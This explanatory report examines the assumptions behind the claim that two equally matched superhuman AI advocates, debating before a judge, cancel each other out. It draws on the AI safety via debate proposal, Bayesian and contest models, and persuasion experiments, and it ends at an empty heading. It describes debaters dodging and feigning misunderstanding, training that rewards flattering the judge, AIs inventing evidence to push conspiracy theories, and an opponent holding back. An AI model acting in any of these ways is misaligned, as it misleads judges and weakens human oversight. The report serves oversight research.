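# Assumptions behind the claim that symmetric superhuman persuasion cancels out

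## What the cancellation claim says and why it is made

The cancellation claim holds that people might protect themselves from an AI that can talk them into almost anything by having an equally skilled AI argue the opposite side, so that the two efforts offset each other. The claim is part of AI safety, the field that studies how to keep capable AI systems from doing harm. It matters most for proposals in which people settle hard questions by listening to two AIs argue.

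Suppose a person asks whether it is wrong for a couple to have a child who will almost certainly enjoy being alive. One AI argues that it is wrong, because nobody can consent to being born and even a happy life contains pain that no one had to undergo. Another argues that it is fine, because a good life benefits whoever lives it. Both argue far better than any human could. This is easier to imagine now that Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, have found AI systems reliably more persuasive than human experts. The person hears both arguments and then decides.

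In this report, the person is the *judge*, though a judge can also be another AI model. Each AI is an *advocate*, whose job is to argue for one answer. An advocate's *push* is the change its case would cause in the judge's view if the judge heard only that case. The *baseline* is the view the judge would hold if neither advocate had spoken. The *merits* are whatever really favours one answer, as opposed to an advocate's skill in arguing for it. A push usually reflects both merits and skill. For example, the point about consent may move the judge partly because it is a good point and partly because the advocate knows how to put it to this particular person.

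The full claim, that two superhuman advocates arguing before one judge would cancel each other out, has no standard statement and no well-known defender, so any precise version of it is a reconstruction. Jones and Bergen (2024) come closest in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*. They give several reasons why persuasion by large language models, the systems behind chatbots, might have little influence on the public. One is that the effects of AI-written content for both sides of an argument might "simply cancel out". They mention this possibility only in passing, and they have adverts and political campaigns in mind more than a judge reaching a verdict.

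### The 2018 debate proposal

The two-advocate design comes mainly from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at the AI company OpenAI. The paper addressed a problem with supervising AI systems. People train these systems partly by rewarding good answers, which stops working once the answers are too hard for people to check. Sam Bowman credits the paper and the work around it in his talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, where he presents a later design and warns that "debate" now covers several different schemes.

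The proposed remedy is a game in which two AI agents answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge then decides who won, following an instruction to pick, for example, whoever said "the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, meaning that one agent's gain is the other's loss, and each agent earns a reward only for winning. There is no separate reward for truth because nobody can measure truth without relying on the judge.

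In the paper's example, two agents debate where the judge should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which is warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one agent has nothing left to say that it expects to change the judge's mind. The judge only has to follow the one line of dispute that the agents pick out by looking for each other's weakest points, instead of surveying every fact about Alaska and Bali.

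A mathematical version shows why a liar might be at a disadvantage in such a game. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers lie below some enormous number, and the judge can only add, subtract and test a single number for primality. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which together imply a count for the upper half. If her total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too, and Bob says which. Alice then has to split that half in the same way. The range halves each round until it contains one number. The judge tests that number and catches the lie, despite being unable to do the full count.

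Irving and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. If both sides play perfectly, a judge limited to quick computations can settle any problem in PSPACE (roughly, whatever a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes). The same judge checking a single unopposed answer can settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy for human debates and do not claim that the result carries over.

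For human judges, the proposal rests on the paper's hypothesis that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, the authors hope that the best strategy for both agents is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They say that whether it is true in any given setting is an empirical question.

This hypothesis is much stronger than the claim that pushes cancel, and the paper's one experiment shows the difference. The judge was a simple image classifier trained to recognise handwritten digits from six randomly chosen pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time. Two players saw the whole image. Each declared a digit, one truthfully and one falsely, and they took turns revealing real pixels to the judge, six in all. Both used the same search method to choose pixels, so neither was more skilled. If they had merely offset each other, the honest player would have won about half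 the games. Instead it won 88.9%, presumably because an image of a 5 has more pixels that look like a 5 than like any other digit. The honest player's share fell to 74.4% when the liar did not have to commit to a digit in advance.

Cancellation alone would defeat the 2018 scheme, because the agents choose their own answers and may even choose the same one. If every debate left the judge exactly at the baseline, an agent would win by giving whatever answer the judge already favoured, and training would produce agents that flatter the judge. The scheme needs the true answer to keep an advantage when the debaters are equally skilled.

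*Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes experiments OpenAI researchers ran in 2019 to test whether honesty has an advantage when human debaters are evenly matched. One debater defended the right answer to a tricky physics puzzle and the other defended a wrong one, in front of judges who knew less physics. In free-form debate, the dishonest debater could often dodge questions, pretend to misunderstand them and steer attention away from the weak step. Judging stayed unreliable even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on a debate. The team concluded that an even match was not enough and that honesty needs a "fundamental, systematic advantage". They turned to stricter rules that might supply one, such as requiring each round to focus on a single disputed claim.

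Irving and colleagues stress that nobody has to lie in their 2018 game, since nobody has to defend an answer they would not have picked. In the physics debates and the happy-lives case, by contrast, each side's answer is fixed beforehand, as it is for lawyers. If one answer is worse, somebody has the job of making it look better.

### Two readings of cancellation

"The pushes cancel" can mean two things. On the *return-to-baseline reading*, the judge ends with the view they started with. On the *merits-only reading*, rhetorical skill has no net effect and the judge decides on the merits.

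Both ideas appear, under other names and with no AI involved, in an essay on political argument by Scott Alexander (2017), *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*. Alexander imagines a health agency and the tobacco companies making rival documentaries. Some days the agency has the better film and people smoke less, other days the companies do and people smoke more, and overall smoking stays the same. That is a return to baseline. Alexander calls documentaries and rhetoric symmetric weapons, because they work equally well for whoever holds them. Logical debate, at least under good conditions, is an asymmetric weapon, stronger in the hands of the side that is right. If the symmetric weapons offset each other and the asymmetric one remains, the result is the merits-only reading. (Alexander's films even out over many contests, incidentally. A judge who hears one debate gets one draw, and may get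 the day on which the wrong side had the better film.)

The two readings can give opposite verdicts on the same case. Suppose the judge's view of the happy-lives question lies on a scale from −10 (certain that creating such lives is fine) to +10 (certain that it is wrong), and the judge starts at −2. The real considerations are worth 5 points to this judge on the "wrong" side and 2 on the "fine" side, and each advocate's skill adds 4 points to its own case. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that pushes add. The pushes are then +9 and −6, so the judge moves up by 3, which is exactly the difference in merits. On the merits-only reading, the judge therefore finishes at +1 and concludes that creating happy lives is wrong. On the return-to-baseline reading, the judge finishes at −2 and concludes that it is fine.

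For the judge to finish at −2, the pushes would have to be equal, at 9 points each way. The advocate with the weaker case would then need 7 points of skill to its opponent's 4. One reading therefore requires equal pushes and the other equal skill, and two advocates cannot meet both requirements when the merits favor one side. The readings agree only if the merits happen to balance, or if the judge had already taken all of them into account before the debate began.

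The two readings also imply different kinds of protection. A return to baseline leaves the judge no worse off for having listened, which has some value if the alternative is a single persuader with an agenda. But the judge learns nothing and keeps their starting view, whether it was good or bad. Anyone who hopes to learn from a debate needs the merits-only reading. Irving and colleagues want that reading, since they worry about whether debate can move people away from "initially wrong moral sentiments". OpenAI's plain-language account of the proposal, *AI safety via debate* (2018), also lists value-laden questions, with biased humans as judges, among the things still to test.

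### The case for the claim

The main argument for cancellation is that each advocate can answer the other's tricks. Irving and colleagues accept that a strong enough AI might talk a human into something dangerous through text alone. They doubt that one short sentence could do it, so they would keep the statements short and let the opponent win by pointing out the attempt while it is still under way. The opponent has a reason to do this, because the game is zero-sum, and should have the ability, because both agents can be copies of one model trained by playing against itself. Researchers dispute whether exposing a manipulation is as easy as carrying one out.

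A lone persuader has no opponent to check it. Beth Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion* tries to define highly competent persuasion by an AI. In this definition, a person talks to an AI for as long as they like, knowing that it is an AI and may be lying to them. There is about an even chance that they come away trusting it more than their other sources and continue to do so for the next few days, unless some other system convincingly persuades them otherwise. Including a second advocate is an attempt to provide that opposing persuasion from the start.

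Courts are the familiar precedent, since jurors who cannot assess a technical question hear expert witnesses from both sides. OpenAI used this comparison to explain why a person might judge a debate between AIs that understand the subject better than the person does. Irving and colleagues also compare debate to the board game Go, where an amateur who watches two professionals play a single game can make a fair guess at which is stronger without being able to evaluate their moves. This comparison is somewhat favorable to debate, because anyone can count the score at the end of a Go game.

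Another argument relies on the opponent's failure to find a flaw. Introducing an interview with Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours says that if one AI may attack another's position from any direction and the position always survives, that suggests no line of attack would have worked. It also acknowledges that nobody knows whether honesty is the best strategy in such a contest. Barnes, interviewed by Daniel Filan (2021), adds that a win is evidence only if the losing side was really raising the relevant criticisms. An opponent that holds back makes a bad answer look as though it had survived scrutiny.

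In the same interview, Barnes gives a more basic reason for taking debate seriously. If we cannot hope that "humans slightly favor the truth when things are perfectly evenly matched", the outlook is poor whatever method we use. This hope is close to the merits-only reading. Barnes's reasoning explains why people keep returning to the idea, but it shows only that we would like the claim to be true.

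### The four assumptions

For the pushes to cancel in the way the claim requires, four things have to hold:

1. The two advocates are equally capable, and equal capability gives them equal persuasive effect.
2. Persuasive effects in opposite directions add and subtract, so that an argument one way can take back what an argument the other way has done.
3. The advocates' interests are fully opposed, so that whatever one gains the other loses.
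4. The judge's change of mind is a simple sum of the two pushes, whatever the order or manner in which they arrive.

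## A model of the judge in which equal pushes cancel

The simplest formula that makes the cancellation claim true is:

**final log-odds = starting log-odds + merits + (push of A − push of B)**

A and B are the two advocates, and a positive total means the judge leans towards A's answer. If the pushes are equal, the bracket is zero and the judge ends at the starting view plus the merits, which is the merits-only reading. The judge would return to baseline only if B's push exceeded A's by exactly the amount of the merits.

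The formula counts the merits separately, so "push" in the bracket has a slightly narrower meaning than before and covers only the part due to skill.

### Log-odds, and why evidence adds

The odds of a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false. A 50% chance means odds of 1, and a 90% chance means odds of 9. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. With natural logarithms, a 50% chance gives log-odds of 0, 90% gives about 2.2 and 10% gives about −2.2.

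Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief, multiplies the old odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so evidence adds on this scale.

Arbital's *Bayes' rule* has an example in which one of two friends, Andrew or Betty, is picking you up from the airport, and you start out thinking they're equally likely. You see a blue car, which is twice as likely if it's Andrew. It honks, which is four times as likely if it's Betty, and it got there before you did, which is twice as likely if it's Betty. The evidence for Betty, counted in factors of two, is −1, +2 and +1. That adds up to +2, so the odds are 4 to 1 that it's Betty, or an 80% chance.

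The statistician I. J. Good, who worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, states the rule in *Weight of Evidence* as "initial log-odds plus weight of evidence = final log-odds". Turing used this method in the codebreaking work in 1941. Good compares the weights to those in the scales of the goddess of justice, with positive weights in one pan and negative weights in the other. The weights cancel when the two pans hold the same amount.

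Plain probabilities don't add in this way. Good considers three shifts, from 50% to 75%, from 75% to 100%, and from 90% to 115%. Each adds 25 points, but the first takes moderate evidence, the second takes absolute proof and the third is impossible. Equally strong evidence also moves a probability less when it is near 0% or 100%. In another of Arbital's examples, five pieces of evidence each double the odds, and the probability goes from 50% to 67%, 80%, 89%, 94% and 97%. The first piece adds 17 points and the last about 3. So a study that measures persuasion in percentage points can find different effects for the same push, depending on where its subjects started.

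Good states that simple adding requires the pieces of evidence to be independent, both if the claim is true and if it is false. Otherwise the second piece counts for whatever it is worth *given the first*, which may be more or less than it is worth alone. Debates can break this condition because B's case is partly a reply to A's. Suppose A's case rests on one statistic and B shows that A made it up. B's point would be worth nothing to a judge who had never heard the statistic, but after A's case it removes everything A gained. The formula adds the pushes as they would be if each case were heard alone, so it leaves out this dependence.

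### Working the numbers

Suppose the judge starts with log-odds of 0, favouring neither answer, and the only genuine consideration favours A and is worth 0.5. If both advocates push with a strength of 4, the final log-odds are 0.5 and the judge is 62% confident in A's answer, just as they would be on the merits alone.

A second advocate is useful because, with only one, the judge's confidence depends almost entirely on which one speaks. A push of 4 multiplies the odds of the speaker's answer by about 55. If only A speaks, the log-odds are 4.5 and the judge is 99% confident in A's answer. If only B speaks and the judge still notices the genuine consideration, confidence in A's answer is 3%.

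If B is slightly better, with a push of 4.2 to A's 4, the judge ends at 57%. B's push is 5% stronger, but the judge still leans toward the side with the better merits. B's advantage of 0.2 is also tiny in absolute terms, at a little less than one deciban, Turing's unit for weight of evidence. A deciban multiplies the odds by about 5/4, and Good describes it as roughly the smallest weight that human judgment can perceive. The judge would probably not notice B's advantage as a difference in the quality of the two cases.

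If both pushes are ten times larger, the same 5% edge becomes decisive. With 40 for A and 42 for B, the log-odds are −1.5, and the judge is only 18% confident in A, the better answer. The merits are still 0.5, but the gap between the pushes has grown from 0.2 to 2. The break-even point is a push of 10 for A, where B's 5% edge equals the merits.

A push of 40 is absurd, since it multiplies the odds by more than a hundred million billion, and no argument should move a sensible judge that far. But the same problem occurs with much smaller pushes. Raising someone's belief from one in a million to 99% takes a push of about 18, and a persuader who can do that could reasonably be described as able to talk a person into almost anything. At that level, a 5% edge for B leaves the judge about 40% confident in A's answer, on the wrong side of 50%.

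### A court that weighs one side's evidence against the other's

Economists arrived at a closely related formula while studying lawsuits, lobbying and advertising. *Persuasion as a Contest* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2009; published in *Economic Theory* in 2012) models a court in which a plaintiff and a defendant each spend resources to produce evidence. The court sees the evidence but not the spending, and takes the evidence at face value, ignoring each side's motive for presenting it. It then updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and gives a verdict. Skaperdas and Vaidya use Bayes' rule because it gives the inference a consistent structure, and they don't think real courts reason exactly this way.

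Let A be the plaintiff, B the defendant, and π the court's prior, which is the probability it assigns to A being right before it hears anything. The derivation has three steps.

1. The court judges the two sides' evidence by its ratio. If the strengths are E_A and E_B, the likelihood ratio in A's favour is E_A / E_B. Skaperdas and Vaidya defend this partly by analogy with perception, since people seem to judge brightness and loudness by ratios too.
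2. By Bayes' rule, the court's new odds are its old odds, π / (1 − π), multiplied by E_A / E_B.
3. The strength of a side's evidence depends on its resources and on the truth. Let R_A and R_B be the resources, and let *f* be a function, the same for both sides, that converts resources into evidence. Let φ be the help that truth gives, a number between 0 and 1 that is above ½ when A is right. Then E_A = φ × *f*(R_A) and E_B = (1 − φ) × *f*(R_B).

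Together these give the court's final probability that A is right:

**πφ*f*(R_A) / [πφ*f*(R_A) + (1 − π)(1 − φ)*f*(R_B)]**

If the two sides have equal resources, *f*(R_A) and *f*(R_B) are the same number and drop out:

**πφ / [πφ + (1 − π)(1 − φ)]**

Here the two sides' efforts cancel completely, so the court would end up with the same view whether each side spent a thousand dollars or a billion. Skaperdas and Vaidya point out that a plaintiff and a defendant can both greatly increase their legal spending without improving the court's chance of discovering the truth.

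When equal resources cancel, the result still depends on the court's prior as well as on the truth, and the two can conflict. If the prior is 0.6 and being right gives no advantage, so that φ is 0.5, the court stays at 0.60. With a prior of 0.3 and a φ of 0.6, A is right and has somewhat better evidence for the same money, and the result is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.28), or 0.39. The court has moved towards the truth but still thinks that A is probably wrong. With equal resources, the true side ends above 50% only if φ is greater than 1 − π, which is 0.7 in this example.

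φ can also favour the wrong side. Skaperdas and Vaidya normally expect the truthful party to find evidence more easily, but they mention people made ill by asbestos, who may struggle to prove what caused the illness even when they are right. In a later chapter, *Contested Persuasion*, they allow "truth" to mean how close a proposal is to the decision-maker's own preferences. That makes sense for lobbying, but for the question about happy lives it would make φ a measure of how well each answer fits what the judge already values.

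The full version of the model has two more parameters. One is a bias that multiplies the likelihood ratio, so the court counts one side's evidence for more than the other's. If the court halves the weight of A's evidence relative to B's, A loses 0.69 in log-odds. That outweighs merits of 0.5 in A's favor and leaves a court with no prior leaning at 45% for A, even though the advocates are equally skilled. Skaperdas and Vaidya give the example of financial regulators who have absorbed the outlook of the industry they regulate. This bias has the same effect on the court's final view as a different prior, so one can't tell from the verdict alone which of them the court had.

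The other parameter is the court's sensitivity to evidence, an exponent on the ratio E_A / E_B. In the example with a prior of 0.3, raising it from 1 to 3 moves the court from 39% to 59%, enough for the right verdict. But higher sensitivity magnifies the advantage of having more resources as much as the advantage of being right. If the court has no prior leaning, B can offset a φ of 0.6 by producing evidence at 1.5 times A's rate, however sensitive the court is.

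### Ratios and differences

The two models give different results as both advocates become stronger, because the outcome depends on the difference between the pushes in the first model and on the ratio between the two sides' evidence in the court model. The table uses the earlier starting point and merits and gives B a 5% edge throughout.

| Strength of A | Strength of B | Confidence in A's answer, difference form | Confidence in A's answer, ratio form |
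|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.2 | 57% | 61% |
| 10 | 10.5 | 50% | 61% |
| 20 | 21 | 38% | 61% |
| 40 | 42 | 18% | 61% |

In the ratio form, a 5% edge for A's opponent hurts A by the same amount at every level of strength, because 42 / 40 equals 4.2 / 4. If this form describes superhuman persuasion correctly, rough equality between the advocates is enough. In the difference form, a match that is close enough for today's advocates may be far too loose for stronger ones later.

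Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared the two forms as general descriptions of conflict, including wars and lawsuits. A side that makes no effort loses everything in the ratio form as soon as its opponent makes any, but keeps some chance in the difference form. Hirshleifer thought the ratio form might suit battles under idealised conditions, with full information and an open battlefield, and that the difference form would fit better where information is imperfect, the losing side can hide and the winner gets tired. A human judge with limited attention seems closer to the second case, though this is an analogy, not evidence about persuasion.

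Despite how different the two forms look in the table, the court model is the log-odds model with each side's push equal to the logarithm of the strength of its evidence, because the logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms. Raising the strength of the evidence from 4 to 40 then adds only 2.3 to the push. The two forms differ in how capability turns into push. If push rises in proportion to capability, a fixed percentage gap becomes more dangerous as AI improves, but if push rises with the logarithm of capability, it doesn't. A claim that two AIs are within 5% of each other therefore has to specify which quantity the 5% refers to.

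Researchers who test AI debaters usually avoid the problem by measuring skill through wins. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) fits Elo-style ratings, like those used in chess, in which the chance that one debater beats another depends on the difference between their ratings. The ratings come from the results, so a given gap always means the same chance of winning. They are useful for checking whether two debaters are evenly matched in front of a particular judge, but they can't show how persuasive either one would be alone.

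Ratings can also be used to estimate the merits term. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) rates each debater twice, once when arguing for the correct answer and once when arguing for an incorrect one. The debater is the same in both roles, so the gap between the two ratings reflects the side it was given. Every debater in the study had a higher rating on the correct side, so the merits term was above zero, at least on those questions.

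### When both sides may or may not find evidence

In the court model so far, each side always has something to show. Skaperdas and Vaidya also study a version in which a side either finds one piece of evidence or comes back with nothing, and spending more improves its chances. The court's average final view is then:

**π + *u*·h_A − *d*·h_B + *c*·h_A·h_B**

Here h_A and h_B are the two sides' chances of finding evidence, *u* is how far the court's view rises when only A has evidence, and *d* is how far it falls when only B does. The last part, an interaction term, corrects the total for cases in which both sides have evidence.

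Suppose the court starts at 30% and the two pieces of evidence are equally strong, each multiplying the odds by four in its own side's favour. A's evidence alone raises the court to 63%, B's alone lowers it to 10%, and both together leave it at 30%. Since the rise is 33 points and the fall is 20, the interaction *c* must be −13 points. The evidence cancels in log-odds, but there is an interaction in percentage points because a court at 30% has further to rise than to fall. Finding such an interaction in an experiment therefore doesn't necessarily mean that cancellation failed.

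The case in which both sides have evidence raises a more serious problem. Two superhuman advocates would presumably always find something to say, so h_A and h_B would both be close to 1 and the result would depend almost entirely on what the court believes after seeing both pieces of evidence. In their general version of the model, Skaperdas and Vaidya require only that this belief lie between the beliefs the court would reach from either piece alone, which in the example allows anything from 10% to 63%. To get a simpler formula, they then assume that the court believes the same thing after seeing both pieces as it would after seeing neither, so cancellation is an assumption of this version of the model.

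*Difference-Form Persuasion Contests* (Skaperdas, Toukan and Vaidya, 2016) keeps that assumption and shows that equal spending doesn't guarantee equal chances. In its model, each side's evidence has a potency, which measures how far it can shift the audience. Suppose A's potency is 0.8 and B's is 0.4, in a contest that is otherwise even. If each side has a 50% chance of finding its evidence, A wins 55% of the time. If each has a 90% chance, A wins 52%. A's advantage comes from the occasions when only one side finds evidence, which become rarer as both sides' chances rise from 50% to 90%. When both sides find evidence, A's greater potency doesn't help it, because the two pieces are always assumed to cancel.

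### When the judge has to say yes or no

Many judges have to give a verdict, and the verdict depends on whether their final probability is above a threshold. A small move, such as from 62% to 57%, changes the verdict only if it crosses that threshold. Skaperdas and Vaidya consider a court that finds for the plaintiff if and only if its final probability is above some threshold, such as 50% for "more likely than not" or a much higher one for "beyond reasonable doubt". They derive the threshold from how bad each kind of mistake is. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the court should convict only above 90%.

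Under this rule, when both sides know the court's starting view, a tiny difference in push can decide the outcome. In the log-odds example with merits of 0.5 and a 50% threshold, A with a push of 10 always beats B with a push of 10.49 and always loses to B with a push of 10.51. Economists compare this to an auction in which every bidder pays but only the highest gets the prize. A side that falls just short gets nothing, and in the 2018 debate game it would get no reward in training either, because an agent is rewarded only for winning.

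The cliff disappears when the advocates don't know the judge's starting view. Skaperdas and Vaidya show that if the court's prior could equally well be anything from 0 to 1, A's chance of winning is a smooth function of the two sides' evidence. With a 50% threshold, evidence that is 5% stronger for B reduces A's chance from 50% to just under 49%. Among a thousand judges whose starting views are spread evenly over that range, the same mismatch would change about twelve verdicts. So a small mismatch between advocates may do little harm across a population but still decide the verdict of a person whose starting view is close to the threshold. A superhuman advocate might also be good at working out that person's starting view.

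### Do AI judges add in log-odds?

The judge may itself be a language model, which researchers can test much more precisely than a person. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) used two separate influences to try to shift a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, towards personas such as a psychopathic one. They asked the model whether various statements were things it would say. One influence was up to 128 example answers in the prompt. The other was steering, which means adding a chosen pattern directly to the model's internal activity.

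The two influences added in log-odds. A formula with one term for each predicted the model's answers on held-out data with a correlation of 0.98. When Bigelow and colleagues steered the model away from a persona, it needed more examples before it adopted that persona, much as the formula at the start of this section predicts for opposing pushes. Near the boundary, a small change in either influence could flip the model's behaviour.

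This is good evidence that the additive scale can describe an AI's behaviour, but neither influence was an argument. Later examples also counted for less than earlier ones, and the formula fits the model's average behaviour better than its individual answers.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a reason for caution about the weights themselves in *Same Answer, Different Future*. They gave nine models evidence about a possibly biased coin, then showed them further tosses to measure how firmly they held their estimates. An estimate based on 64 tosses should carry as much weight as 64 new tosses. When the models had read the tosses as a list, their estimates carried the weight of 20 to 53 tosses, depending on the model. When they had read a summary giving the number of heads and tails, the range was 9 to 151. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

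Two advocates with equally good evidence could therefore fail to cancel out in front of such a judge because one presented a list and the other a summary. The problem shrank when the models first wrote out the counts in their reasoning, and the 64 tosses were then worth between 58 and 67 in either form. Making an AI judge restate both sides' evidence in the same form before deciding looks like an easy precaution, though arguments about ethics are harder to restate as counts than coin tosses are.

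### Where the four assumptions enter the formula

Under the assumption of equal capability, the two persuaders push the judge by the same amount. But even two copies of one model can push by different amounts, for example if one answer is easier to make attractive than the other.

The minus sign in front of B's push represents the assumption that B's push counts fully against A's. If B's argument could undo only half of what A's had done, pushes of 4 and 4 would leave the judge at 92% instead of 62%.

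Opposed interests guarantee that B uses its whole push, and uses it against A. An advocate that gains something from A's success might hold back. If B used only half its strength, the judge would again end at 92%, so the final figure can't reveal whether B's argument failed or B wasn't really trying. (Economists have a separate argument that competition between opposed parties can bring out all the facts. It concerns what the advocates disclose, while the formula takes their pushes as given.)

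The formula assumes that the judge simply adds up the pushes. It has no term for who spoke last, whether one argument answers the other, or how far the judge has already moved. Suppose B speaks second and the judge gives the second speaker 10% extra weight. With pushes of 4 and 4, the judge's confidence in A's answer falls from 62% to 52%. With pushes of 40 and 40, it falls to 3%, even though the advocates are equally matched. A judge who averages the positions they hear, instead of adding up pushes, would need a different formula.

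## Whether equally capable advocates have equal effects

Two copies of the same AI model are equally capable, but how much each one persuades the judge also depends on how much it is allowed to say, how easy its side is to argue, how readily it argues that side, and whether the judge is listening.

### How much each advocate may say

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026, since revised) reports on 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat, typically about 14 minutes long, with a human or AI who argued for the proposal. A control group instead chatted with an AI about something non-political.

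Ordinary people recruited online moved opinions by 4.7 points relative to the control group, professional canvassers by 6.9, the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 7.2, and elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. The AIs beat the debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the proposals, had done about eight hours of paid preparation and could win prizes of up to £1,000. Of the people who opposed a proposal at the start, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, against 24–34% for the groups of human persuaders.

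Coaching didn't close the gap between the debaters and the AI. Forty-three of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they scored 9.7 points, which was not a statistically significant improvement and was still 4.1 points below the AI's score.

The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited the length and speed of its messages. Without limits, it wrote 294 words per message with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the AI was held to about 55 words and 92 seconds, the difference between it and the debaters was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7, and it did 4.2 points worse than it had without limits. The limits removed about 30% of the AI's effect without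 making it any less capable, and they would likewise reduce the effect of one of two identical advocates if they applied only to that one.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI persuades by giving people a lot of information. The limits cut its output from about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of *accurate* claims explained 75%. Participants were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. Their feeling that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

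This evidence is weaker than the experiment with the limits, since nobody varied the number of claims while holding everything else fixed. The fit is also imperfect, because the coached debaters matched the slowed-down AI with fewer than half as many claims. Coaching added about 1.6 claims, or 54%, to a debater's typical conversation, which implies a total of between 4 and 5.

Hackenburg and colleagues fit a straight line with the number of claims on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling of claims goes with roughly the same gain in persuasion. If claims account for the whole 4.2-point loss, a doubling is worth about 2.6 points and a 5% edge in claims is worth about 0.2, whether the advocates make around ten claims each or around a hundred. Small gaps would then matter no more as advocates get stronger, as in the ratio form, which is mildly encouraging for cancellation. But nobody knows whether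 the pattern continues for AIs far more persuasive than today's.

Equal word limits would remove one source of inequality, but two advocates with the same model and limits may still differ in training or instructions. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes an earlier British study with more than 42,000 participants and 19 language models. Extra training aimed at persuasion and an instruction to fill answers with information each affected persuasiveness more than model size did.

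Each participant in the Hackenburg experiments heard only one side, so the experiments don't test whether opposing arguments cancel out. They also can't show how far the same AI would have moved people against the proposals, which the debaters had picked because they expected to argue for them well.

Among the 2,782 participants who re-rated their views 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. A judge who decides straight after a debate is subject to the full immediate effect, but if two equally persuasive advocates speak at different times, the earlier one's effect may have faded more by the time the judge decides.

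### Which side is easier to argue

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested the same AIs as advocates for and against conspiracy theories. Each of the 3,996 American participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. An AI was then randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory, after which the participant rated their belief again. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

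The table gives the average shift in the direction the AI was arguing. In every row except the third, the researchers told the AI it could invent evidence.

| AI | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
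| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

When the AIs were free to lie, the true side had no consistent advantage. GPT-4o did about equally well promoting conspiracy theories and debunking them. Claude did 6 points better when promoting and Gemini did 9 points better when debunking, though the margins of error are nearly as large as those gaps. If the gaps are real, two copies of Claude arguing opposite sides would tilt the judge towards a conspiracy theory, and two copies of Gemini would tilt the judge away from it. A handicap to correct for this tilt would have to be measured separately for each model, and probably for each topic.

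The near-equal figures for GPT-4o are good news for cancellation only on the return-to-baseline reading. Participants in the first experiment started with an average belief of about 55 out of 100. If the two sides' effects add together, hearing both from GPT-4o would leave participants close to 55, still half-believing something that is almost certainly false. The facts favoured the debunking side, but the promoting side made up for that, at least partly by inventing things. In the version with safeguards removed, about 27% of the checkable claims made for the theories were false, compared with 12% of those made against them.

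Requiring accuracy gave the true side an advantage. It cut the effect of promoting a theory by roughly two-thirds and left debunking about as effective as before. Assuming again that the advocates' effects add together, two copies of GPT-4o under this rule would move the judge about 6 points towards the truth. This is the sort of result expected under the merits-only reading, and it came from a rule that applied to both advocates but weakened one much more than the other.

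Under the rule, the AI could still mislead people by picking out suggestive facts and leaving out the context that explained them. Belief in the theories rose even when it made almost no false claims. An accuracy rule might have less effect in a debate over whether it is wrong to create happy lives, since both advocates could make their whole case without stating anything false.

Two advocates who are equally persuasive on average may still have unequal effects on the person judging. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the debunking side moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the promoting side, which more often produced small changes. Women moved about 4 points further than men when the AI argued against a theory, but the sexes did not clearly differ when it argued for one.

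The comparison also depends on which effect one measures. In the experiment with the newer models, participants also wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. Debunking cut the share of participants who would publicly post in favour of their theory by 24 percentage points. Claude and Grok, which had raised private belief by more than 20 points, raised that share by only about 9 points each, and neither increase was statistically significant. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public, where being wrong could hurt their reputation. A judge who has to announce and defend a verdict might be similarly careful, though nobody has tested this.

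After GPT-4o had raised people's belief in a theory by about 12 points, the researchers had a second GPT-4o correct the false claims. This lowered belief by about 15 points, leaving people slightly more sceptical than at the start. The second GPT-4o was no more capable than the first, but it could read the whole earlier conversation, including the first one's instructions, and participants had just read a notice that the first AI might have used false information. An opposing advocate in a debate would have to earn credibility without such a notice.

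### Whether the model will argue its side

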